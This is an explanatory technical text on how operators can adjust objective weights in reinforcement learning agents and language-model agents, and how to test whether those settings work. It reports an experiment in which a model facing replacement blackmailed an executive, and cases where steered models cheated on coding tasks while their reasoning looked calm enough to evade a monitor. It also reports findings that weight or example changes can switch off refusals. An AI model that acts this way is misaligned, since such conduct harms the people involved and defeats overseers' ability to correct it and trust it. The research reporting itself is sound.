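The robot learns its values at a cost weight of 0.5, when its policy is to drive through the bay. The operator then raises the weight to 1. At the start of the next trip, the robot's values for the bay road are still based on driving through the bay, so the road scores 6. The long route scores 7, so the robot takes it. Both scores are correct for the old policy, but the robot has missed the side gate, which would have scored 7.4. With accurate values, choosing this way is never worse than keeping the old policy, but it can be worse than the best plan.

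Learning each value under its own best policy would not help. The reward estimate would be based on the robot going through the bay and earning 10, while the cost estimate would be based on it turning off at the gate and incurring 1. At a cost weight of 1, the bay road would appear to be worth 9, but no route has that value.

Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend the method from rewards to any quantities φ that designers can measure, such as parcels, near misses or noise. The agent learns the expected discounted total of each quantity:

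$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\Big], \qquad Q_w^\pi(s,a) = w \cdot \psi^\pi(s,a)$$

An operator can then put a weight on something that carried no reward in training. If the delivery robot had learned to predict its own noise, the operator could raise the weight on quietness when the neighbours complained.

Generalised policy improvement deals with part of the side-gate problem by storing these totals for several policies. In each situation, the agent takes the action that looks best when followed by whichever stored policy suits it best:

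$$a^* = \arg\max_a \max_j \; w \cdot \psi^{\pi_j}(s,a)$$

Suppose the robot also stores a policy, learned at a cost weight of 2, that turns off at the side gate. When the operator sets the weight to 1, the bay road is worth the larger of 6 and 7.4, so the robot takes it and then turns off. If the values are accurate, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy at the new weights. It can still miss a plan that no stored policy comes close to. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) adds that storing and evaluating several sets of values can take a lot of memory and computation, and that behaviour may not change smoothly from one set to another.

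### A library of specialists

Designers can also train a separate policy for each setting and load the nearest one. Abels and colleagues describe a 2005 version by Natarajan and Tadepalli. Whenever the weights change, the agent saves its policy and that policy's average result on each objective. It then starts from the saved policy that scores highest at the new weights and continues learning. A frozen library of policies works the same way, but without further learning.

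An agent trained on only one trade-off does not always perform better than a general agent. Capobianco and colleagues compared their general agent, which has 18 weights, with specialists in five styles. The electric-shock specialist did 56% of its damage in the requested way, compared with 41% for the general agent, but it won only 71% of its battles, compared with 99%. The close-combat specialist was slightly ahead on both measures. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that learning other styles may have given the general agent more varied experience and more useful internal features.

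Switching between specialists can also have side effects. Fumarola and Ruan trained 64 specialists, one for each combination of four values of three settings. When a small change in the settings caused a switch from one specialist to another, the action probabilities changed by an average of 0.41 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.08 for a single conditioned policy. An operator who asked the delivery robot for slightly more care might find that it also chose different corridors for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, a library has an advantage for oversight because it contains a finite number of policies, and a test team can examine every one before deployment.

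### Fumarola and Ruan's agent

The International Conference on Machine Learning's website lists *Mood Manifolds* under *Knobs of the Mind*, an Amazon expo demonstration by Ruan, Fumarola and Torres at the 2025 conference, so *Mood Manifolds* was part of a sponsor's demonstration and not a conference paper.

The agent has three inputs: a reward weight, a cost weight and a temperature dial that runs from 0 to 1. A small side network turns them into a multiplier and a shift for each feature in the last two shared layers of the main network, a technique called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM:

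$$h_{\text{next}} = \sigma\big(g(m) \odot \mathrm{LN}(Wh + b) + \eta(m)\big)$$

Here m stands for the three settings, g for the multipliers and η for the shifts. W and b are ordinary parameters, LN brings the features to a common scale, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If one feature responds to nearby ghosts, the side network can amplify it when the cost weight is high and mute it when the weight is low.

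Two further outputs, called critics, estimate future reward and future cost separately. Training combines these estimates using the current weights, as in the identity above. Both critics also take the settings as input, so they learn to estimate what the agent will collect under its policy for those settings. This avoids the error that sent the delivery robot along the long route.

The dial τ sets the temperature T that divides the action scores:

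$$T = T_{\min}\left(\frac{T_{\max}}{T_{\min}}\right)^{\tau}$$

With limits of 0.1 and 10, for example, a dial setting of 0.5 gives a temperature of 1. Turning the dial up always raises the temperature, but this does not guarantee more random behaviour in every situation, because the dial setting is also an input to the side network, which can change the scores.

At the start of each training episode, Fumarola and Ruan drew a reward weight between 0.5 and 3, a cost weight between 0.05 and 3 and a dial setting between 0 and 1. In a fifth of episodes they used one of four named combinations instead. The settings stayed fixed until the episode ended, so the agent never trained on a change in the middle of a task. Two extra training terms penalised abrupt changes in behaviour between neighbouring settings and near-identical behaviour across different settings.

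They trained each design 12 times from different random starting points, in a maze with ghosts and in a dungeon with lava and monsters. They then froze the policies and measured the hypervolume, which is the share of all combinations of reward and safety that at least one of an agent's results matches or beats. A run counted as collapsed if the agent behaved almost identically at every setting.

| Agent | Maze | Dungeon | Collapsed runs (maze) |
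|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trade-off, no settings | 0.36 | 0.31 | – |
| Settings used only in training | 0.39 | 0.34 | – |
| Temperature only | 0.51 | 0.46 | – |
| Settings appended to the observation | 0.72 | 0.65 | 3 of 12 |
| FiLM | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1 of 12 |
| FiLM and separate critics | 0.86 | – | 1 of 12 |
| The same with the temperature dial | 0.88 | – | 1 of 12 |
| Full design | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0 of 12 |
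| 64 specialists | 0.85 | 0.79 | – |

The library of specialists has only 64 results to contribute, whereas a conditioned policy can add results from the settings in between. The specialists' lower score therefore does not mean that each was worse at its own setting. Fumarola and Ruan say their agent approaches the specialists at the settings they were trained for but does not beat them everywhere.

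The last column matters most to an operator. When the designers only appended the settings to the observation, a quarter of the runs produced an agent with a control that barely worked. None of the 12 runs with the full design failed this way, but that result is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five. The operator therefore has to test the particular trained copy that will be deployed.

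Fumarola and Ruan also report results for six named settings in the maze:

| Setting | Reward weight | Cost weight | Dial | Return | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 141 | 2.4% |
| Reward-seeking | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 167 | 5.8% |
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 132 | 0.9% |
| Exploratory | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 148 | 3.1% |
| High reward, high caution | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 158 | 1.6% |
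| Low reward, high caution | 0.5 | 3 | 0.2 | 96 | 0.4% |

Switching from the reward-seeking setting to the cautious one reduced return by about a fifth and collisions by more than four fifths. The neutral setting is a poor default, because the setting with high reward and high caution has the same ratio of reward weight to cost weight but earned more and collided less. Doubling both weights makes the entropy term count for less in the agent's objective, which may explain part of the difference.

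The agent also responded fairly predictably at 96 settings outside the named ones. When Fumarola and Ruan estimated each result from neighbouring settings, the average error was about 5% of the normalised scale. The error was 11% when they had only appended the settings to the agent's observation. The design needs a cost signal during training. Extreme weights can make the agent freeze or take unsafe shortcuts, so an operator still needs an admissible range for the weights.

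### Exploration and the discount factor as inputs

To respond to changes in the discount factor, an agent has to learn separate values for different discount factors or take the discount factor as an input. Adding up stored values does not work. At a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 10 in ten steps has the same value as an immediate reward of 5.99. At 0.90, the delayed reward is worth only 3.49 while the immediate one is still worth 5.99, but an agent that has stored only the number 5.99 cannot tell which reward it came from.

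DeepMind's Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was trained on 57 Atari video games and was the first learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all of them. Its network takes as input one of 32 numbered pairs of an exploration weight and a discount factor. The exploration weight multiplies a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The discount factors run from 0.99 to 0.9999, which corresponds to horizons of 100 to 10,000 steps. Long horizons help in games such as Skiing, where players learn only at the end how much time their missed gates have added.

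An earlier version, called Never Give Up, learned a single value for game points and bonus together, and its training was sometimes unstable. Badia and colleagues used two networks and added their outputs:

$$Q_j(s,a) = Q^{\text{points}}_j(s,a) + \beta_j\, Q^{\text{bonus}}_j(s,a)$$

where $\beta_j$ is the exploration weight of pair j. They trained both networks on the same policy, so the sum does not mix incompatible plans like the robot's imaginary score of 9.

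In Agent57, a small program chooses the pair. Before each episode it compares the pairs' recent game scores, then usually picks a promising pair and sometimes picks one at random. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor built on this design. The program chooses pairs to raise the score, so this is automatic tuning, but an operator could make the same choice by hand. The operator would be limited to the 32 pairs, and because these tie strong exploration to short horizons, could not select an agent that both explores boldly and plans far ahead. The novelty bonus also differs from temperature in a way that matters for safety, because it gives the agent a reason to seek out unfamiliar places rather than just making its actions more random.

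### Where the settings should enter the network

*MoMo* (2026), which describes a robot arm planner with an adjustable safety preference, suggests why appending settings to the observation gives weak results. A position near an obstacle may be a sensible waypoint for a bold plan but a poor one for a careful plan. If the preference only masks the network's final description of a position, every earlier layer processes the position the same way for both plans. *MoMo* therefore uses FiLM in every layer of the part of the network that describes positions.

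Another solution is to mix several small networks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, trained a humanoid robot with five of these, called experts, which they placed at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a line between two objectives. The expert at position x receives a share proportional to

$$x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}$$

where α rises with the weight on one objective and β with the weight on the other. If α is 4 and β is 2, the three middle experts receive 6.5%, 34.8% and 58.7%, and the outer two receive nothing. Compared with letting the network learn the shares itself, this formula increased the hypervolume by 2.5% when the robot was getting up after a fall and by about 43% when it was walking.

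In simulated falls with all the weight on saving energy, the robot used 463 joules and withstood 62% of strong pushes. With all the weight on stability, it used 666 joules and withstood 97%. The same trade-off appeared on a real Unitree G1 robot. The formula handles only two objectives. Li and colleagues, like Capobianco and colleagues, kept the basic task rewards outside the adjustable weights. An operator therefore cannot accidentally switch off the robot's incentive to stand up, but also cannot use the weights to make it abandon the task.

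*Walking the Weight Manifold* (Benjamin, Daruwalla and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes all the network's parameters depend on the setting. In the simplest case, the parameters lie on a straight line, and the setting picks a point along it. Training at one point moves the whole line, so what the network learns at one setting carries over to the others. This worked better than supplying the setting as an extra input, but these results come from image tasks, not from agents that act.

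Even when the weights enter the network at a suitable point, the policy can fail to respond to them if training merges the objectives badly. Suppose that, after weighting, an action is 3 points better than expected for speed and 2.9 points worse for safety. If training adds the two first, only 0.1 is left to learn from. Ambadkar and colleagues found that objectives pulled the network's parameters in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps, and that adding them early removed 60% to 65% of the learning signal. They argue that this cancellation weakens learning, and that a conditioned policy can also settle on one safe average behaviour whatever the weights. They therefore limit the update for each objective separately before weighting it, and penalise the policy for behaving similarly under different weights. When practice was limited, their single network outperformed collections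 of 200 networks.

*One Policy, Many Styles* casts doubt on late weighting as a general rule. In one humanoid simulator, combining the objectives at the start gave about three times the hypervolume of combining them after limiting each one separately. In a second simulator, combining them later gave the larger hypervolume. Combining early caused more unintended changes in other objectives in both simulators, so an operator who needs to change one objective at a time has reason to prefer combining them later. Designers will probably have to try both methods on their own robot.

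### Choosing a method

A conditioned policy adds little overhead when it runs. Fumarola and Ruan's agent needed 0.7% more parameters and about 3% more computation per decision than an agent without settings. Most of the work comes earlier, because the designers have to cover the whole range of settings in training and then check that the policy responds. This method suits robots that have a good simulator and operators who want to make fine adjustments, such as raising a cost weight gradually as a corridor fills.

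Separate values suit agents that choose among a modest number of complete options, such as the delivery robot's routes. They are also the best choice when the operator wants to see why the agent chose an option, or may later need to weight something the designers measured but did not reward. The computing resources required grow with the number of objectives multiplied by the number of stored policies. The method works only with weighted sums, and its results become less reliable as the new weights differ more from those used to produce the stored policies.

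A library requires a full training run for every entry. That is hard to justify for 64 entries, but a library may be the simplest option for a robot that needs only a normal mode and a careful mode, particularly if a regulator wants to certify each mode separately.

If an agent is already deployed without any of these, the operator can at most adjust its temperature without new training. The designers may be able to do much of that training from old logs, as Nauman and colleagues did with stored experience, but only if the logs recorded reward and cost separately.

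## Settings for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a mail server, and reading the results. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually train it to give answers that score well with a reward model, a second network that imitates people's judgements. They freeze the model before deployment, and no reward function runs while it works. Training can also teach a model to act on its estimate of what its grader wants, but an operator has no setting that changes this estimate. A firm that uses such an agent to schedule its delivery robots therefore has no penalty weight to raise after a near miss.

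Instead of changing objective weights directly, operators can bring back a reward model while the language model generates text, change the language model's input text, or change its parameters or activations.

### Putting a reward model back in

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, left the language model frozen and ran a smaller set of trained adjustments beside it as a reward model. The operator sets a preference vector w, which gives each objective a weight, with the weights summing to 1. The reward model takes w as an input and gives its own probability for each possible next token. The system then multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1:

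$$P(y_t) \propto \pi_{\text{frozen}}(y_t)\;\pi_{w}(y_t)$$

Suppose a customer asks a delivery firm's agent to leave a parcel in an unlocked shed. The frozen model gives 60% to a reply that begins with "Sure" and 40% to one that begins with "Before". With most of the weight on helpfulness, the reward model gives the same replies 70% and 30%. Multiplying the two models' values for each reply gives 0.42 and 0.12, and rescaling these to sum to 1 puts "Sure" at 78%. With most of the weight on harmlessness, the reward model gives 20% and 80%, and "Sure" drops to 27%.

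The training resembles that of conditioned policies in games and robots. Lin and colleagues drew random weights and trained the reward model on each objective in proportion to its weight. They tested it on a small open model, Alpaca-7B, with 1,500 prompts and 11 weight settings, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. The hypervolume was 113.4, compared with 99.3 for an earlier method with a separate reward model for each objective. The average score under the requested weights rose from 0.80 to 2.59. A system that did well on every objective would score well here even if it ignored the weights, although Lin and colleagues use this score to measure how well the answers match the operator's preferences. The results also spread fairly evenly along the frontier as the weights changed, which is better evidence of control.

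One test prompt was a request for advice on committing insurance fraud without getting caught. The model gave advice when all the weight was on helpfulness and refused when all of it was on harmlessness. Changing the weights can therefore switch off a refusal, so the permitted range has to exclude putting all the weight on helpfulness. The tests covered only single answers, but an agent can do damage through a series of tool calls that each look harmless, and a reward model trained on pairs of answers has not been trained to score such a series. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes that facilitators of public debates shift similar weights between rounds, within limits agreed beforehand, but this design is untested.

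An operator may recognise good behaviour without being able to put a weight on it. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model that takes examples instead of weights. Each example is a prompt with a better and a worse answer. After reading the examples, the reward model gives every new answer a utility u, and the probability that answer A is better than answer B is

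$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Changing the examples changes the utilities without retraining. On a standard test, the model picked the better answer 60.5% of the time with one example and 70.8% with 64. A conventional reward model with no adjustable input scored 70.2%, so the benefit is flexibility more than accuracy. Using a single example is also unreliable, with a standard deviation of 15 points across four runs on safety questions.

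Hong and colleagues then reversed the preference in a share of the examples, from none to all, and counted how often the reward model followed the reversed preference on new moral dilemmas. With 64 examples, this rate differed from the share of reversed examples by 7.6 percentage points on average, so intermediate settings work roughly as intended. In other tests, the reward model followed examples that favoured harmful or dishonest answers up to 89% of the time, so anyone who can edit the examples can also use them to make the reward model favour such answers.

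A reward model only scores answers. An operator could use one to control a running agent by having the agent draft several actions and carry out the highest-scoring one. Hong and colleagues instead used the scores to train a model in mathematics.

### Controllers outside the model

Many operators reach a model only through a company's interface, which gives them no access to its internal numbers. They can still change its system prompt, the standing text that comes before a conversation. Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, trained a controller to do this automatically. After each answer, another model scores its quality q and its safety s. If the scores are too low, the controller picks one of 11 ways to rewrite the prompt, for example by adding the earlier attempts or a summary of them, and the language model tries again. The controller's reward is

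$$r = q^{6}\, s^{4}$$

and falls to zero if a critical safety score is below a threshold, such as 0.8. Scores of 0.9 on both give a reward of only 0.35. The exponents set a trade-off between two objectives, but the controller learned its policy under them, so changing them means retraining it.

On unsafe prompts, the average reward across four language models rose from 0.305 without the controller to 0.818 with it. Most of the improvement came from retrying with feedback. A fixed rule that always added the full history reached 0.807 and beat the controller on two of the four models. Orme and colleagues used the same evaluator to train the controller and to measure its success, so an unsafe answer that the evaluator misjudged would count as safe.

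Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a supervisor on agents that answer questions through many searches. These agents sometimes lose sight of the task. One had already found the actress it needed, then ran three more searches about the same film. At each step, the supervisor estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how much an intervention would affect the outcome. This estimate, v, and a threshold, c, determine the probability p that it steps in with a correction:

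$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{v/(1-v)}{c/(1-c)}$$

The operator can change c without retraining anything. If v is 0.3, lowering c from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the probability of a correction from 30% to 79%.

Across seven sets of questions, an untrained supervisor improved the agents' scores by 1.84 points. A trained one improved them by 6.66 points with an average of 0.93 corrections per task, and by 17.11 points when it intervened as often as possible. In a team of agents with five roles, the untrained supervisor made the results worse, while the trained one added 5.34 points. The threshold for intervening therefore controls how closely the supervisor manages a running agent. But the supervisor learned only from success at the task, so more corrections make the agent better at its assigned task, which doesn't help an operator who now wants it to give more weight to something else.

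### Adding a direction to the internal state

Activation steering changes the model's internal state as it runs. Every layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for text that shows a trait and for text that lacks it, and use the difference between the averages as the trait's direction, v. They then add a multiple of this direction at a chosen layer:

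$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, v$$

Here h is the original list of activations, n adjusts for their usual size, and α is the strength, which the operator can change at any time. The model's parameters stay frozen. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a direction that affects whether an agent calls a tool. The direction also worked on new tasks and interfaces, although some tests required a new strength. An operator might use it to make an agent less ready to act.

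Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic applied the technique to emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, and derived a direction for each word from the model's activations on the stories. They then had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and ranked the activities by Elo score, the rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read half of the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303.

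The researchers steered the model as it read descriptions of particular activities, which made those activities more or less attractive and changed the model's choices. This differs from changing a reward weight. A higher weight on honesty, for example, would favour the more honest option wherever it appeared.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes an experiment in which an early version of the model acted as a company's email assistant. The agent learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction raised this rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Moderate "anger" also raised it, but with strong "anger" the agent exposed the affair to the whole company instead. An operator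 who tracked only blackmail could have mistaken this for an improvement.

Steering with the "desperate" direction also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. In some cases the model's written reasoning still looked calm and methodical, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss the effect.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotion directions alter the model's output but do not reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage rather than a lasting state of the assistant. Both points are reasons not to treat the directions as weights on a stable objective, even though they can change what an agent does.

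### Side effects of steering

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering a model towards one behaviour affects its other behaviours. They studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and the detection of harmful intent, in three open models. They steered towards each behaviour that responded reliably, at five strengths that left the text coherent, and had another model score the answers on all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. A typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions.

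The effects were often asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Engineers sometimes check for side effects by measuring how similar two directions are. This check cannot capture the asymmetry because it gives the same result in both orders. It explained at most 23% of the variation. Low similarity to the direction for refusing requests did not mean that a direction was safe. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a direction would spread through later layers. They correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases.

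A side effect can remove a trait the operator wants to keep. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a therapy assistant that should be warm but not sycophantic. Steering against sycophancy alone also made the model much less warm. The paper proposes making the steering directions for the two traits perpendicular, but the results from Ong and colleagues suggest that this will not always prevent side effects.

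Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when it produces the intended change, according to several findings cited in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). The paper examines whether the same problem occurs when developers use persona directions, which represent traits such as sycophancy, during further training. Operators should therefore repeat safety tests even after changing a setting that seems unrelated to safety.

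*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods on two small open models. Side effects generally grew as steering became stronger. Every activation-steering method that had a larger intended effect than a well-written prompt also had more side effects. On the smaller model, the strongest steering method raised the intended trait by 1.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2 and reduced the relevance of the answers by 0.48 points. A prompt raised the trait by 0.96 points and reduced relevance by 0.11. When users wrote in languages other than English, the intended effect mostly survived but the side effects tended to grow, so tests in English alone would have underestimated the side effects.

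### Reasoning effort

Model providers also let operators set how much work a model does. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The level becomes part of the prompt, so the frozen network receives it as an input, much as a conditioned policy receives a cost weight. Several models accept a new level mid-conversation. Docker's documentation lists similar levels for OpenAI's models, including "none", which turns reasoning off in GPT-5.6 and later.

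At a lower level, an agent reasons less and makes fewer tool calls. Anthropic explains that the agent also plans less, explores fewer options and checks its finished work less. In long agent tasks, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at the low level.

Raising an agent's effort level can reduce human oversight. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, its coding agent reads more files and verifies more at higher effort, but also gets further through a task before checking in with the user. At lower effort, it is more likely to ask for context. An operator who raises the level as a precaution after an alarm may therefore get more checking by the agent but less contact between the agent and a person. An operator who wants more of both has to ask for the contact in the prompt.

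The same level also produces different amounts of thinking in different models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic advises customers to repeat their tests when they switch models.

### Why temperature and time horizon don't carry over

As with the delivery robot, sampling temperature divides a language model's scores before they become probabilities. However, the robot samples a whole route, while the language model samples one token at a time. Suppose an agent chooses between two plans at odds of 9 to 1, then writes a 200-token command, with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the correct token at each step.

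| Temperature | Chance of choosing the second plan | Chance of writing the command correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 82% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.2% |

Doubling the temperature replaces all the odds with their square roots. The agent tries the second plan more often but almost never writes a correct command. Real agents can repair some errors, but a new strategy still requires one different decision followed by many consistent ones, and a higher temperature makes all of them more random. Often a higher temperature changes only the wording of the plan.

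An operator who wants to explore strategies can ask the agent for several distinct plans and compare them. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) instead uses activation steering to guide a model's exploration towards steps that make progress on a problem.

Operators have no setting that corresponds exactly to a discount factor, because a deployed language model usually has no explicit rewards to discount. The "time horizons" that evaluators publish for AI agents measure how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an agent can complete, not how much the agent values later results. Effort settings do not control that either, so an agent at maximum effort could still spend hours on a plan that saves a warehouse money this week and costs it more next year.

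An operator can tell an agent that only results before Friday count, or limit the length of its run. Anthropic's documentation mentions an advisory token budget for a whole agent task. Telling an agent that its run will end soon is similar to lowering its discount factor, if that factor is interpreted as a chance of survival, but it may have side effects. Anthropic's researchers saw the "desperate" direction become more active when the model detected that it was using up its tokens. Adding this direction increased cheating, so a tight budget might too, but the researchers did not test this by varying the budget.

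Developers could train a true horizon setting by giving the agent different discount factors as inputs, as Badia and colleagues did for Atari games. The training tasks would need rewards with different delays, and the tests would need to give the agent a choice between an early result and a better, later one.

### Written priorities

An operator can also write an order of priorities into the system prompt, for example safety before speed and speed before cost. Words can express a strict ranking, which a weighted sum cannot enforce, but they do not allow fine adjustment. When an operator replaces "important" with "very important", the size of the change is unknown, unlike when they raise a cost weight from 1 to 2.

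Some developers also train models on a constitution, a document that sets out principles and how to rank them. Editing the document does not change a deployed model until the developer retrains the model or puts the new text in its prompt.

The comparison by Yang and colleagues gives some reason to prefer prompts to activation steering. But their prompts mostly asked a model to express a concept in its answer, which is easier than keeping to a ranking of priorities when a deadline and a safety rule conflict. An agent also reads emails and web pages, which may contain instructions that contradict the operator's. A reward weight stored outside the text does not have this weakness. To test a written ranking, an operator should reverse two priorities and check whether the agent's actions reverse in tasks where they conflict, since mentioning safety more often is only a change in style.

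### Which settings change the objective

The same test works for the other settings. If a setting changes the objective, it should shift choices between competing outcomes in the same direction across many situations, even when the agent does the same amount of work.

| Setting | What it mainly changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | Objective, for single answers | It reweights learned preferences for each goal |
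| Examples for a reward model | Objective, if the scores select the agent's actions | The examples define which outcome is better |
| Automatic prompt rewriting | How well answers meet a fixed standard | The trade-off is built into the trained controller |
| Supervisor's threshold | Amount of correction | The supervisor always pursues success at the task |
| Activation steering | Style or tendencies, sometimes choices | One direction affects many behaviours |
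| Reasoning effort | Amount of work and consultation | It sets no ranking of outcomes |
| Sampling temperature | Randomness of wording and actions | It leaves the order of the token scores unchanged |
| Written priorities | Objective, if the agent follows them in conflicts | The text ranks the outcomes directly |

The preference vector is the closest match to the delivery robot's cost weight, but it requires access to token probabilities and its tests did not involve agents. For an operator who has only a provider's interface, written priorities are the most practical way to change the objective. The operator should keep the effort level fixed while testing the priorities, because changing it can also alter how many checks the agent makes and how often it consults a person.

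## Testing whether each setting does what its label says

An operator who raises the delivery robot's cost weight expects safer trips but may not get them. "Cost weight" is only the designers' name for a number they used in training, and the trained network may respond to it weakly, not at all or in the wrong direction. The usual measures of success can miss all three faults.

### How an agent can score well and ignore its settings

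Researchers usually judge an agent with adjustable weights by its hypervolume, the range of outcomes that its results match or beat. They run the agent at many weights and pool the results without keeping track of which weights produced each one. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore score well while ignoring its weights completely.

The delivery robot's short route has a reward of 10 and a hazard cost of 4, and its long route has a reward of 8 and a cost of 1. Within the region where reward is above 0 and cost is below 5, a robot that switches routes correctly covers an area of 34, and one that always takes the long route covers 32. If the second robot drove slightly better and earned 8.6 at the same cost, it would cover 34.4, more than the robot that follows its setting.

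Another common measure, expected utility, does include the weights:

$$EU = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{v \in F} \; w \cdot v\Big]$$

For each set of weights w, expected utility takes the best result v from the agent's whole pool F, then averages over the weights. If a fault makes the robot take the short route at high cost weights and the long route at low ones, its pool of results is the same as the obedient robot's, so its expected utility is the same too. Taking the maximum assumes that the agent picks the best result for each set of weights, which is what a tester needs to check.

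### Measuring the response

de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring controllability, the degree to which a change in a setting produces the intended change in behaviour. For each objective d, they rank the tested settings by the weight on that objective and again by the return the agent earned on it. They then compute the correlation between the two rankings, known as Spearman's coefficient:

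$$\rho^d = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(R(W^d),\,R(V^d)\big)}{\sigma_{R(W^d)}\;\sigma_{R(V^d)}}$$

W holds the weights, V holds the returns, and R replaces each number with its rank. The coefficient is 1 if raising the weight always raises the return, −1 if it always lowers it, and near 0 if there is no consistent relation. Suppose a tester tries five cost weights in increasing order and the robot's safety ranks 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. One neighbouring pair is out of order, so the coefficient is 0.9.

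The rank correlation coefficient doesn't measure the size of an effect. If each increase in the cost weight lowered the collision rate, but only from 2.40% to 2.36% over the whole range, the coefficient would be 1, although no operator would notice the difference. A robot that has only two routes and switches once, halfway along the range, scores about 0.87, even though no other change in the weight affects its route. Testers therefore need to plot the results as well as compute the coefficient.

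### Results in three games

de las Heras Molins and colleagues trained 30 copies of an agent with adjustable weights in each of three games. They did the same for an ordinary agent with no settings. They selected the best runs by playing strength and by return at equal weights, then tested the adjustable agent at 30 evenly spaced combinations of weights. The second game is a battle arena in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In the third, many snakes compete for food.

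| Game | Hypervolume, no settings | Hypervolume, adjustable | Correlation of each weight with its own objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | Clearing several lines at once 0.87; dropping quickly 0.73; rotating 0.70 |
| Battle arena | 1.33 | 0.37 | Gaining experience 0.74; staying alive 0.52; destroying towers 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | Avoiding collisions 0.96; eating food −0.16; eating other snakes' remains −0.66 |

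In two of the three games, the agent with no settings had the higher hypervolume. The agents ranked the same way on expected utility. In Tetris, all three weights did what their labels say. In the battle arena, the tower weight had almost no effect, and in Snake, the agent ate fewer remains when the weight on eating them was higher. With only 30 combinations, chance alone could easily produce the values for towers and food, but it is very unlikely to produce the −0.66 for remains.

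De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the design of the Snake rewards. The problem may be that the weights sum to 1, so more weight on remains means less on avoiding collisions. The snake loses 1 point for a collision and gains only 0.01 for a piece of remains, so a snake with less weight on avoiding collisions may die before it can eat much. Scale may also explain the tower results, since destroying a tower earns 4.53 points, perhaps enough to make the agent pursue towers at almost any weight. If so, designers should bring the rewards to a common scale before they apply the weights.

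An average over the objectives would have hidden these faults, because Snake's 0.96 offsets its −0.66. The figures also come from copies chosen for playing well, so another copy of the same agent might respond differently.

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict between coverage and following the weights in a simulated city where agents allocate resources. The paper rescaled the rank correlation to run from 0 to 1, so a score of about 0.5 should mean no relation if the rescaling is linear. In one task with 100 kinds of demand, a network designed for graphs raised the hypervolume from 7.9 million to 33.7 million but lowered the correlation score from 0.82 to 0.54. A buyer who compared only the hypervolumes would have chosen the network that is harder to control.

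Jiang and colleagues also measured the share of an agent's results that no other result from the same agent beat on every objective. For one method that scored well on hypervolume, this share was only 9% to 22% on three tasks with five objectives. An operator who picked a setting for that agent would usually have done better on every objective with a different setting.

### Dead zones and jumps

A setting can work correctly and still have no effect over much of its range. In the mining-cart task of Abels and colleagues, the weights fall into seven regions, each with its own best policy. Two regions favour the first ore, two favour the second, two favour quickly collecting either, and in the last the cart should stay at its base. Within each pair, the cart should accelerate more gently in the region with the higher fuel weight.

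As with the delivery robot's routes, the best policy changes only when the weights cross a boundary. An operator who slowly raises the fuel weight might see no change, then gentler driving, then no change again, and then a cart that does not leave. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also found that returns on some objectives stopped rising beyond a certain weight.

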